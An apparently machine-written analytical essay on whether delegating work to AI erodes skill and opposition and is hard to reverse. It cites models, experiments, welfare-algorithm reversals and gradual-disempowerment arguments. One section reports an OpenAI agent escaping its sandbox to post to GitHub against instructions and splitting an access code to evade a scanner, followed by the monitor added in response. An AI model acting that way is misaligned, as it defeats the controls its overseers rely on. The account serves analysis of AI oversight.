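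## Lost skill and lost opposition: when those who could take the work back are gone

Benefits officers who stop deciding claims can lose skill, just as a developer can who stops reading an agent's commands. Lower costs, changed attitudes, precedents and defaults make the next delegation more likely. Lost skill can also do this, but it mainly makes delegation harder to reverse, because the office must rebuild its ability to decide claims before it can take the work back.

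Delegation can also remove the people who would have argued for going back. Officers who decide claims every day know how to do it, and they have jobs to defend. If the office stops replacing them when they retire, it loses both their skill and their opposition.

### How practice and delegation affect each other

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who does many similar tasks and can hand any share of them to an AI system with a fixed skill, θₐ. Her own skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. Her delegation, p, is the share of tasks she hands over.

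Her skill changes at the rate

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ].

The term (1 − p)(1 − θ) is what she learns from practice. It is larger when she does more of the tasks herself and when she has more left to learn. The term Δpθ is what she forgets, and Δ sets how fast unused skill decays. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps her skill between 0 and 1.

Her delegation changes at the rate

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

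Here (1 − θ)² measures how badly she does the task alone, and (1 − θₐ)² how badly the AI does it. She delegates more when the AI does better than she does and less when it does worse, and κ is how fast she adjusts.

Suppose an office fixes delegation at 30% and Δ is 2. A worker's skill, θ, settles where learning balances forgetting, so 0.7(1 − θ) = 0.6θ, which gives θ = 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. She reaches that level whether she started as a novice or an expert.

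Her starting point matters once she can adjust how much she delegates. The model then has two stable outcomes. She either masters the task and delegates nothing (θ = 1, p = 0), or she delegates everything and loses her skill (θ = 0, p = 1). Between them is a saddle point, where she performs exactly as well as the AI and learning exactly balances forgetting:

θ = θₐ, p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ).

A person exactly at the saddle point would stay there, but almost any small change would send her towards one outcome or the other. The boundary between the two outcomes is a curve that runs through this point and rises with skill. A person who starts above the curve delegates too much for her level of skill and ends up with none, while one who starts below it ends up mastering the task.

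With an AI skill of 0.5 and Δ still at 2, the saddle point is at θ = 0.5 and p = 1/3. Two officers start with a skill of 0.4 and κ = 3, Huang and Vishnoi's default, but one delegates 20% of her claims and the other 30%. Both improve at first and delegate more, because the software is still better than they are. The officer who began at 20% overtakes the software when she is delegating about a quarter of her claims, and then takes the work back. The officer who began at 30% reaches a skill of only about 0.43. By then she delegates around 40% of her claims and starts to forget faster than she learns. As her skill falls, the software looks better by comparison, so she delegates even more.

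She would have seen no sign of a problem in her early results. Working alone, she would have started with a performance loss of 0.36, and handing 30% of the claims to the software cut this to about 0.33. Eventually the software handles all the claims, with a loss of 0.25. If she had never used it, her loss would have fallen towards zero.

### Why better AI makes the loss of skill more likely

If the AI's skill is 0.8, the saddle point moves to θ = 0.8 and p = 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11. The boundary rises with skill, so an officer with a skill of 0.4 now keeps her skill only if she starts by delegating less than 11%. The officer who delegated 20% and recovered when the AI was less skilled now loses her skill.

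She delegates more as long as the software outperforms her, and she now has to reach 0.8 instead of 0.5 before her results give her a reason to take work back. Meanwhile, she gets less practice. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the low-skill region grows as AI skill increases. A better model can therefore determine whether a small early delegation leads to a large one, as well as being a common cause of both.

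In the model, the officer's skill recovers slowly if she works without AI. She needs nearly twice as long to reach a skill of 0.8 from 0.05 as from 0.5. Her work would also be very poor at first, with a loss of 0.90 compared with 0.25 for the weaker software. To reverse the delegation and get the officers' skill back, a manager would have to accept much worse decisions for a while.

Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show what kinds of long-run outcome are possible and did not calibrate it to real people, so an office cannot use it to work out whether 20% is a safe share or how many years its officers' skill would last. Complete forgetting is also an extreme assumption. In one variation, the person learns something by studying the AI's answers and keeps some of her skill even under full delegation. Huang and Vishnoi report that two separate outcomes persist in this and several other variations,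 but they have a full proof only for the main model and rely partly on simulations for the others.

The assumption that she gets regular feedback on her work is more realistic for a student with a teacher than for a benefits officer. If she overestimates the software, she loses her skill under a wider range of conditions.

### What happens when the AI is taken away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 US adults recruited online. In the first, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with a chatbot that already had each solution and would give it to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and the group worked on three more problems alone. A control group worked on all 15 without AI. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong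 answers did not reduce their pay.

The second experiment repeated this with slightly fewer problems and a short test beforehand. The third used reading comprehension questions, five with the chatbot and three without. The table gives the average results after the chatbot was removed.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Effect on solving (*d*) | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
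|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved fewer problems in each experiment. It also skipped more problems, though in the experiment with a pretest that difference could have been due to chance.

The 17-point gap in the original fraction experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the control group, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. The pretest fixed this by measuring everyone's ability before the chatbot appeared, and the gap shrank to six points.

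Some of the remaining gap arose because people became less willing to try, since people who skip a problem cannot solve it. Based on the averages in the table, extra skipping could explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment. Missed practice probably explains another part, because the control group had just worked through a dozen problems while many people in the AI group copied answers. The participants are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour.

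Liu and colleagues suggest that the chatbot changed how long people thought a task should take. After several instant answers, working alone feels harder, which makes delegating the next task more attractive. This could also help explain why people who had just used a chatbot for two tasks chose it more often for the next two, as Yu and colleagues found.

How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the experiment with a pretest, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and these people later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who said they asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Those who said they had not used the chatbot solved 89%, more than the control group, even though both had worked without help. This suggests that the people who ignored the chatbot were unusually able or motivated, despite similar pretest scores. Such differences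 may also explain part of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a similar pattern in the board games Connect Four and Othello. Participants finished one game position with an AI coach that knew the best next move, then played related positions alone. Those who explained their thinking to the coach tended to play better afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked it for the move tended to play worse (−0.22). Participants chose how to talk to the coach, so better players may simply have had more thoughts to explain.

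### Whether the loss lasts

Neither set of studies measured lasting loss. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot and say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days. Li and colleagues also tested people in the same session.

The earlier studies that Liu and colleagues cite have different limits. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors who perform colonoscopies became less skilled after exposure to AI. Their subjects were professionals working at several medical centres, so the study is more relevant to an office than an online fractions test is. But it was observational, so a change in how much the doctors detected without AI could have other causes, such as a different mix of patients. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied skill formation in programmers, and Liu and colleagues count theirs among the studies with small samples.

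In a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, although a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. In another, by Barcaui (2025), undergraduates who did coursework with AI retained less. This is the only result that Liu and colleagues describe as lasting.

These students mostly failed to gain a skill, whereas an experienced officer would have to lose one. The office may face both problems, but at different speeds. An officer who has assessed claims for 20 years will probably remember much of how to do it after a year of approving recommendations, but a recruit who starts that year may never learn. The office could then seem able to take the work back until its experienced officers retire a decade later.

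### If the software is better anyway

Someone could object that lost skill does not matter if the AI is reliably better. Few people can still extract a square root by hand, and hardly anyone needs to. Requiring officers to keep practising would mean more wrong decisions for claimants, just so the office could return to a worse way of working.

Huang and Vishnoi's model does not refute this, because it assumes that a person who keeps practising eventually outperforms the AI. Suppose instead that the best officers can reach a skill of only 0.7, while the software's is 0.8. Their loss would be 0.09 and the software's 0.04, so the office would do better to delegate everything and let its officers lose the skill.

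Even then, officers may be useful for checking the software's decisions. Suppose the software gets 40 of every 1,000 claims wrong, while officers working alone would get 90 wrong. A skilled officer might catch 20 of the software's 40 mistakes without adding any of her own. If she loses her skill, the number of mistakes rises from 20 to 40, even though the software was always more accurate than she was. Her review has no benefit if she overrules correct decisions as often as wrong ones.

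The office also needs skilled people to find out whether the software is better, and whether it stays better after an update or a change in the law. Appeals and audits provide some evidence, but someone with the skill has to judge the appeals. An office that gives up the skill because the software is reliable may lose its best way of noticing when the software stops being reliable.

People sometimes need a simple skill to learn a harder one, a point Liu and colleagues make about fractions and algebra. In the benefits office, new officers may learn to decide difficult claims by deciding hundreds of simple ones. If software takes the simple claims, the office could run short of people who can decide the difficult ones, which it never meant to automate.

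The objection is therefore strongest for tasks that people can easily check and that do not prepare them for other work. Drafting letters may be one. The objection is weaker for deciding claims, because mistakes can stay hidden and finding one takes much the same skill as deciding the claim.

### Fewer people to object

Volokh describes a "political power slippery slope," in which one law makes a later one easier to pass by changing the balance of political power. For example, if tiresome paperwork leads fewer people to own guns, fewer gun owners are left to vote against the next gun law.

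Suppose a benefits office lets its 100 employees vote on major changes. The 60 who assess claims oppose automatic decisions, and the 40 in other departments favour them. The office introduces claim-sorting software, needs fewer assessors, and does not replace 25 who leave. A vote on automatic decisions would now pass by 40 to 35, although nobody has changed their mind.

Few offices hold such votes, but staff can resist in other ways, such as by striking. If officers decide all 10,000 claims each month, a strike stops every payment. Once software decides the 6,000 simple ones, a strike delays only the other 4,000. That weakens the threat, and officers may also be more reluctant to strike because it would hurt the people with the most complicated cases.

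Lost skill weakens opposition too. An officer who still assesses claims can point to a wrong refusal and explain what the software missed, but one who only forwards recommendations can offer little beyond a general dislike of automation. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that delegation weakens people's abilities, that weaker abilities make it impossible to contest decisions, and that this makes the loss of control irreversible. It offers no measurements of any of these links. "Impossible" also seems too strong, since a claimant can challenge a decision in court without knowing how to assess claims, though her lawyer would still need an expert witness.

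The comparison with gun owners fails in one respect. Someone who gives up his gun may stop caring about gun laws, whereas an officer who loses her job to software has a new reason to care about automation. She no longer has a say in office decisions, but she can still vote in elections, join a campaign or talk to a newspaper.

Leaving posts empty as people retire removes just as many opponents from the office as dismissing staff does, but it creates fewer outside. Dismissing 25 assessors creates 25 people with a grievance, whereas leaving 25 posts empty creates hardly any, because those who would have filled them may never know that they lost anything.

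A can also help B by making its supporters look strong, which Volokh calls political momentum. Legislators, donors and volunteers often cannot tell how much support a movement has, so they judge by what it has won. If the union fights the sorting software and loses, the manager may conclude that the union could not stop automatic decisions either. Some members may conclude the same and stop paying their dues, which would leave the union too weak to stop them.

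This gives opponents a reason to fight A even if they hardly mind it, and a reason to avoid fights they expect to lose. Momentum is easier to reverse than a change in numbers. A successful strike or a scandal over false accusations could restore the union's reputation in a week, but it would not fill the empty posts.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the loss of bargaining power to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments have served people partly because they depended on people. People influence institutions explicitly, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but also because institutions cannot work without their labour, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence protects people more. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever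 been without it.

Most people can buy what they need because they earn wages. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers unless governments redistributed it. Companies would then have less reason to produce what ordinary people want, and unions would have less bargaining power.

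Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. An army drawn from the population has to be motivated, and a competitive economy needs educated workers, so rulers had reasons to extend political rights and build schools. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. If AI systems did the policing and generated most of the tax revenue, a government could ignore its citizens with less risk.

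Their closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Such states can be less responsive to their people and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. The comparison supports the argument, but oil states also differ from other states in their histories and neighbours. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter too.

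They also argue that when a task looks likely to be automated, firms have less reason to train people for it and people have less reason to learn it. That leaves fewer skilled workers, which makes automation more necessary. Expecting B can therefore help bring it about, even before the software can do the work.

A single office that automates its heating grants barely changes how much the state depends on people. This matters only when many offices and firms do the same, and by then people may have lost much of the leverage they would need to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss "effectively irreversible".

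### Whether people would resist in time

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their scenario, displaced people lose power, which leads to more displacement. He thinks displacement would also make people organise against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later destroyed threshing machines. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

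He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, might absorb the shock better than the United States. The "global and permanent" loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would require very different political systems to fail in similar ways.

The criticism is valid, because a model of a slope should include the forces that oppose it. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He also expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to form, people whose jobs depend on the technology. That would strengthen the political power slope. In the office with 100 employees, automation could remove 25 opponents and add five people who run the software and want to keep it.

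Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it. They say people may try to use one source of influence to protect another, for example by passing laws that protect jobs. But companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. AI surveillance might also let a government predict protests and stop them early.

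This reply suggests that the timing of resistance matters more than the anger behind it, not that resistance would fail. A strike by screenwriters puts pressure on studios as long as the studios need screenwriters. The same strike after the studios had replaced most of them would achieve little, even if the writers were angrier and better organised. Skilled professionals may therefore be best able to resist before many of them have lost their jobs, when they have the least reason to.

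People could use that early power to pass laws that protect them later. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers this possibility for a future in which AI systems are much more capable than people. Institutions can protect a weak party by making a strong one suffer losses from conflict, but only while those losses remain large compared with what the strong party can produce. A law that still bound the AI systems after people had lost their leverage would also protect people. But someone would have to enforce it, and the protection would then depend on whether the enforcer shared people's interests.

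The benefits office faces a milder version of this problem. Suppose the law requires a person to decide every refusal, and inspectors enforce it by reading a sample of the files. The inspectors used to be assessors, so they can tell whether a person made the decision or just signed the software's recommendation. When they retire, the office has few assessors left to replace them.

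## When delegation has been taken back, and what stops a slide

Institutions sometimes take work back from AI systems. If delegation is a ratchet, they should have found the systems hard to remove, and harder to remove than to adopt. Dedyaev, who uses "institutional ratchet" to describe welfare systems that drift from helping claimants to policing them, looked for this pattern in six US state and county systems.

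### Six welfare systems

He chose each of the six to show a particular part of the ratchet, and included Los Angeles County to show where the ratchet does not operate.

| System | Why Dedyaev chose it | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, unemployment benefits, Michigan | Drift, then a forced reversal | A system presented as a service accused people of fraud automatically, and appeals became almost impossible |
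| Fraud detection, unemployment benefits, New York | Drift with no outside intervention | An emergency tool from 2020 became permanent and spread to a neighbouring programme |
| HealthChoice Illinois, public health insurance | A law that locks a system in | People who don't choose a health plan within 90 days stay in the one the algorithm picked |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool, child welfare, Pennsylvania | Constant outside scrutiny | Almost nothing changed in nine years |
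| Support for people leaving foster care, Washington | Pressure on the budget | The legislature reinforced the system's supportive aim in 2018 and 2022 |
| Homelessness prevention, Los Angeles County | Conditions for drift, but no drift | No movement towards control in four years |

Dedyaev scored every system on six features at two or three dates, using 52 documents. Drift was concentrated in three features: function (whether a system does what officials said it would do), the quality of appeals, and codification (how far the law ties people's entitlements to the system's output). Human oversight and who pays for mistakes mostly stayed the same.

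His explanation for the drift is that agencies can count savings but not prevented crises, and New York is an example. The state's labour department publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud, but could not document the figure when state auditors asked for evidence.

Dedyaev thinks the two stable features can help stop a slide. The Los Angeles system identifies people at risk of losing their homes, and its output does not count as a decision. If it is wrong, someone may get help they didn't need. It imposes no penalties, so a budget crisis can't turn it into a system that punishes more people. But a stable feature can also preserve a bad arrangement. The Allegheny tool kept its human check for nine years, and families had no way to appeal throughout that time.

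The study is a preprint, and Dedyaev did all the coding himself. Because he chose New York and Michigan as examples of drift, his finding that drift is routine is weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere. One of his reasons for dismissing crises as an explanation for the drift is that both states' systems emerged from the pandemic, but Michigan's MiDAS dates from 2013.

Most of the drift Dedyaev describes also involves no further delegation. When a system keeps the same task but treats claimants more harshly, nobody has handed it a new decision. New York's extension of the tool to a neighbouring programme comes closest to a first delegation leading to a second, but Dedyaev does not show that the department would have gone without the tool there if it had never used it for unemployment benefits.

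### How long Michigan took

Dedyaev's main evidence that reversal is harder than delegation is the nine years he says it took to stop MiDAS's automatic accusations. But according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's own *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, about two years after the practice began. The 2017 agreement made that change binding.

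The Guardian's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud* reports that the state quietly scaled back the $47 million programme after intense media scrutiny, and that employees then reviewed and issued every determination. Bridge Michigan describes a legal battle over compensation that lasted nearly nine years and ended with more than 3,000 people sharing $20 million.

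The agency also reviewed its old cases. MIRS News Service (2017) reports that MiDAS had resolved 40,195 of them by itself, that the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings, and that it was refunding $20.8 million.

The cost of reversing the delegation was the pay and training of the employees who took over the decisions, and Dedyaev gives no figure for it. The refunds and the settlement don't count towards it, because they compensate for past wrongs. Each further month of false accusations would probably have increased that compensation, which was a reason to stop sooner. So MiDAS shows that a bad delegation can be very expensive, but it is weaker evidence that taking the work back is expensive.

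Dedyaev also concludes that a forced reversal does not restore the original arrangement, and that "even under compulsion, the machine is re-entrenched." His only evidence for this is MiDAS, the one forced reversal among his cases. He is right that Michigan did not return to its original arrangement, because the state still polices fraud and claimants still bear some of the cost of errors. But by his own coding, the new legal provision in Michigan restricts how far a claimant's rights can depend on the algorithm's output. If the computer may no longer decide, part of the delegation has been undone.

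Michigan is replacing MiDAS itself. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023) says the new system will speed up claims and help to fight fraud. The benefits part is due later in 2026, according to the agency's *MiUI Unemployment Update*. Helping to fight fraud could mean anything from sorting cases for employees to deciding them, so the contract does not show that automatic accusations will return.

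### Two weeks in Oregon, three years in Arkansas

Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, examined 40 campaigns to get rid of algorithms that critics considered harmful. In 24 of them, at least one organisation had stopped using the system. Most of these organisations made the choice themselves, some of them quickly. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment. It decided to halt the pilot two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about this kind of tool.

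The cases that courts or regulators settled all took much longer. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut many disabled people's hours of home care, and nobody in the state could explain to one of them why hers had been cut. State officials resisted, and getting rid of the algorithm took three years and a court ruling. The state paid $460,000 to three of the people affected, but nothing to hundreds of others.

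In Idaho, lawyers for people in a similar position spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to secure a settlement. Nobody had to spend anything comparable to object to the old assessments, because the algorithm did not exist yet. The cost of reversing the delegation fell on people who had never chosen to delegate.

A Dutch court ordered the government to stop using SyRI, a system for detecting benefits fraud, because it violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. Such a ruling has a wider effect than a decision by one office, because the same reasoning can apply to other systems that use personal data in the same way.

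When one customer stops delegating to a system, others may continue. Palo Alto ended its contract with PredPol, a company whose software predicts where crimes will happen, while dozens of other US cities still had contracts. The Los Angeles police also stopped using the software, and a month later the company changed its name to Geolitica. SoundThinking, another police supplier, later acquired some of Geolitica's technology and still maintains versions of the software.

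### A company that hired people again

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is often cited as a firm that replaced people with AI and regretted it. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in a month, two-thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 human agents. In May 2025 it began hiring human agents again after a pause of about a year. FinTech Weekly's *Klarna Reverses Course on AI Customer Support, Resumes Human Hiring* reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that relying on AI had cut costs but lowered quality.

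But CX Dive reports that the assistant was still handling two-thirds of customer inquiries after the change. Klarna had also never stopped using people, since it outsourced customer service to a few thousand agents. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company hoped to replace those agents with its new recruits, who would work remotely. So the new jobs mainly changed how Klarna staffed the remaining third of inquiries.

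Siemiatkowski denied that this was a reversal on AI, according to Mousicos (2025) in *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* adds that the company still expected its workforce to shrink. Klarna did change its promise to customers, who would always be able to reach a person if they wanted one. That may matter a good deal to a customer with a complicated problem, but it stopped further delegation without reversing much of what Klarna had already delegated.

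### A pause at OpenAI

OpenAI withdrew one of its AI agents from internal use in 2026, then brought it back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this agent, a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. In one test, researchers told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier meant to keep it off the internet, then posted its results to GitHub. In another case, it split an access code in two to get the code past a security scanner.

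OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that follows its whole series of actions, because a single action can look harmless on its own. The monitor can stop the model and alert the user. Limited access resumed several weeks before the article appeared on 20 July. OpenAI does not say how long the pause lasted or what it cost.

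Withdrawing the agent was probably easy because few people used it and nobody outside the company depended on it. The pause also made further delegation easier, because the company can reuse the tests and the monitor when it gives the agent to more people. OpenAI presents this as part of its method of learning from limited use before expanding access. If the safeguards work, that is a good reason to delegate more, but it makes this kind of pause a poor example of a slide stopping.

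| Case | Trigger | Time before the reversal | Known payments | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Press coverage | About two years | $20.8 million in refunds, $20 million settlement | Employees issue fraud findings |
| Arkansas home care | Court ruling | Three years | $460,000 to three people | Officials had to find another way to allocate care |
| Klarna | Poorer service | About a year without hiring | None given | AI still handles two-thirds of inquiries |
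| OpenAI's agent | The agent evaded restrictions | Not stated | None given | Limited use resumed with new safeguards |

We can't compare the total resources needed for reversal with those needed for the original delegation in any of these cases, so none of them settles the third test for a ratchet. They do show that delegation can be reversed, and that this can take anywhere from weeks to years.

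### Reversals that leave no record

Researchers mostly learn about reversals from lawsuits and newspaper stories, and these rarely involve an office that tries some software, is disappointed and lets the licence expire. Suppose 100 offices take work back from AI systems, 90 of them quietly in a week and ten after a four-year legal fight. A researcher who finds only the ten will conclude that reversal takes four years, although the average for all 100 is about five months.

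*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies. It identifies 91 cases in which an organisation abandoned an AI system or a plan for one, 85% of them after deployment. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91 cases, and a shortage of money, staff or expertise in only four.

They also surveyed people who build or manage AI systems, and collected 12 cases of abandonment. The usual reasons in these cases were technical problems, limited resources and conflicts within the organisation. But most of the projects were never put into use, so they provide little evidence about taking work back from a running system. The one that was put into use was a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, and the respondent expected the organisation to reconsider using it if its staff had more time.

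The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Chappidi and Singh excluded systems that an organisation had withdrawn and later brought back, so their 91 cases leave out some of the best evidence for a ratchet. The excluded cases they mention include HireVue, which removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept the rest, and Malta, which stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Quiet returns are as easy to miss as quiet withdrawals, so these sources don't show whether reversals usually last.

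### Why a slide may halt

People can push back against a system when they can see it fail. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations abandoned consumer products faster than systems that governments use on people who may not know about them. When a chatbot for people with eating disorders gave harmful advice, users could post the conversation online. But a claimant who loses benefits often sees only the decision, and may not know that software made it. A benefits office could make failures easier to see by telling claimants when it has used software and publishing how many decisions it reverses on appeal.

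Visibility is not enough to reverse a delegation if the critics have no power. New York's state auditors strongly criticised the fraud detection system but could not force the labour department to change it, and a bill on the subject passed one house of the legislature but never got a vote in the other. Pennsylvania's Allegheny County kept its child welfare tool through nine years of evaluations, press investigations and federal scrutiny, while Oregon dropped a tool with a similar purpose within two weeks of one news story. The difference could be due to a US senator's questions to the Oregon department about racial bias, the fact that the department was still running a pilot, or the officials' own doubts about the tool.

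Delegation is also harder to reverse when other things depend on the system. An organisation can switch off a chatbot without changing much else, but an algorithm that sets people's care hours feeds into budgets, staffing and contracts. When courts struck down systems of this kind, officials had to find a replacement quickly, for example by training people to do the assessments. Michigan could have its employees issue fraud findings, and Klarna still had thousands of human agents, so neither had to rebuild a lost skill from nothing. An office that keeps some experienced staff on the delegated work can respond to a scandal by giving them more of it, while one without such staff may repair the software instead.

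Backlash that stops a bad system can also stop a good one. After a scandal over false accusations, a director may refuse software that would only find people who are entitled to a benefit but have never claimed it. People can make the same mistake before anything has gone wrong, by rejecting a harmless first step because they fear where it will lead.

### A limit that makes the first step safe

This fear causes the slippery slope inefficiency. If the 15 people who wanted digital files but opposed automatic decisions had foreseen that one would lead to the other, they would have voted against the benefits office's proposal to digitise its files, and it would have failed by 40 votes to 60.

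Volokh's remedy is a firm limit on the later step. For example, a constitutional right to own guns could make some gun owners more willing to accept registration, because they would have less reason to fear confiscation. Moderate regulation would then be easier to pass, provided that people trust the courts to enforce the right.

For the benefits office, the limit could be a law that gives every claimant the right to have a person decide their claim. With that reassurance, the 15 could vote for digital files, and the proposal would pass by 55 votes to 45 if all 40 supporters of automation still backed it. But a firm limit also puts off people who wanted the files only as a step towards automatic decisions. If five of the 40 decide that the files alone aren't worth the money, the vote is tied and the proposal fails.

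The limit also has to be harder to change than the decisions it restricts. Once the files are digital, 65 of the 100 prefer automatic decisions. If the right to a human decision were only an office rule, they could vote to abolish it. If changing the rule required a two-thirds majority, it would narrowly survive, because they would need 67 votes. If the right were set by law, the office couldn't abolish it, though a later government that wants to save money could still repeal the law. The 15 therefore have to judge how long the law will last before they decide whether A is safe.

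The law's wording also affects how many officers stay in practice. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims a month, the software would refuse 3,000 of them, and an officer needs 20 minutes to decide one. If claimants have to ask for a person and only 2% do, officers decide 200 claims a month. That takes about 67 hours, or half of one officer's job, and she could hardly take over if the software failed. If the law requires a person to decide every refusal, officers spend 1,000 hours a month on them, which is enough to keep about seven people in practice.

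This stricter version would also give the office a reason to approve doubtful claims, because refusing a claim would take 20 minutes of an officer's time and approving one would take none. Taxpayers would then pay for some claims that the office should have refused, so more of the cost of errors would fall on the state, as it does in Los Angeles. The protection would still depend on officers deciding the refusals themselves instead of signing whatever the software recommends.

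Where no firm limit is available, Volokh suggests that people who fear B might presume against even small steps towards it, and support A only if its benefits are very large. This is safer for them than judging each step by its direct contribution, but it brings back the inefficiency, because the 15 would reject digital files unless the files were far better than paper.

A firm limit can also start a slide. In The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh warns that a right can gradually change attitudes until people want more protection than it first gave them. Claimants who are used to having a person decide their claims may begin to ask why software sorts those claims. If enough people object, the office could lose the sorting software too, even though the law was meant to make it acceptable.

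## How much one act of delegation adds

Anyone who refuses small steps for fear of large ones assumes that a small step does harm beyond its direct effects. Suppose a benefits officer asks a chatbot to draft a letter. The argument that this is more harmful than it seems has five premises.

1. The letter itself does almost no harm.
2. It makes later delegations more likely.
3. Together, the later delegations would do serious harm.
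4. They would not have happened anyway.
5. People will not undo them.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) combines the first two in its account of enfeeblement, the gradual loss of human abilities through dependence on AI. Each decision to rely on AI seems rational in isolation, but it makes acting without AI slightly harder. The premises can be partly true. The letter might make later delegations only a little more likely, and people might undo half of them, so the question is how much harm the letter does.

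### Where the argument could fail

Delegating the letter may do some good. If it saves the officer ten minutes, she loses that time by refusing. Volokh notes that people accept police departments, although creating one may lead to arming it, then to officers willing to shoot innocent civilians, and eventually to a police state. He thinks people need to run that risk. So even if all five premises hold, it follows only that delegating the letter has an extra drawback, not that the officer should write it herself.

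It is harder to believe that one letter changes anyone's later choices, especially if the officer has already used the chatbot 500 times. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how such small effects could build up unnoticed. His model concerns an AI system that can only give advice, which a person is free to ignore. If ε is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice, then after each message it becomes

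(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. A message can build reliance even when it recommends exactly what she would have done anyway. Someone who checked each message for its effect on her behaviour would then find none, even though she was following the advice more often.

With η at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, her reliance levels off at two-thirds. One reliance-building message at the start leads her to follow about 0.67 more recommendations in the long run, but the same message after her reliance has levelled off adds only about 0.22. The five-hundredth letter matters less than the first because her reliance has less room to grow. Oberman calls his equation a deliberate caricature, and these numbers are not based on data.

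Even if the letter leads to a thousand others, those may all be harmless too. The argument works only if some later delegations are of a worse kind, such as letting software refuse claims, or if individually harmless delegations cause harm as they accumulate.

Harm that accumulates over many delegations is easy to underestimate. Suppose an office plans to automate the work of 40 assessors, one post at a time. Automating one of those posts will leave the office unable to take the work back, which will cost it £4 million, but nobody knows which one. If every post is equally likely, automating each has an expected cost of £100,000, even though 39 of them will turn out not to have caused the loss. If the office knows it can still take the work back until 30 posts have gone, automating the first matters only if it makes later automation more likely.

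The later delegations might also have happened without the first, because better models and lower prices attract every office. The evidence against this explanation is limited. When Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to use a chatbot, those people used it more on the next tasks, but the experiment lasted only minutes.

Finally, people may take the work back. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. The reversals in Oregon and Michigan count against any claim that delegation is always permanent. But temporary delegation can still do harm. If software wrongly refuses claims for two years, those claimants lose out even if officers take over afterwards. Reversal limits the harm to two years instead of 20,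 so it is much easier to show that a letter does extra harm than that it contributes to permanent disempowerment.

### The multiplier

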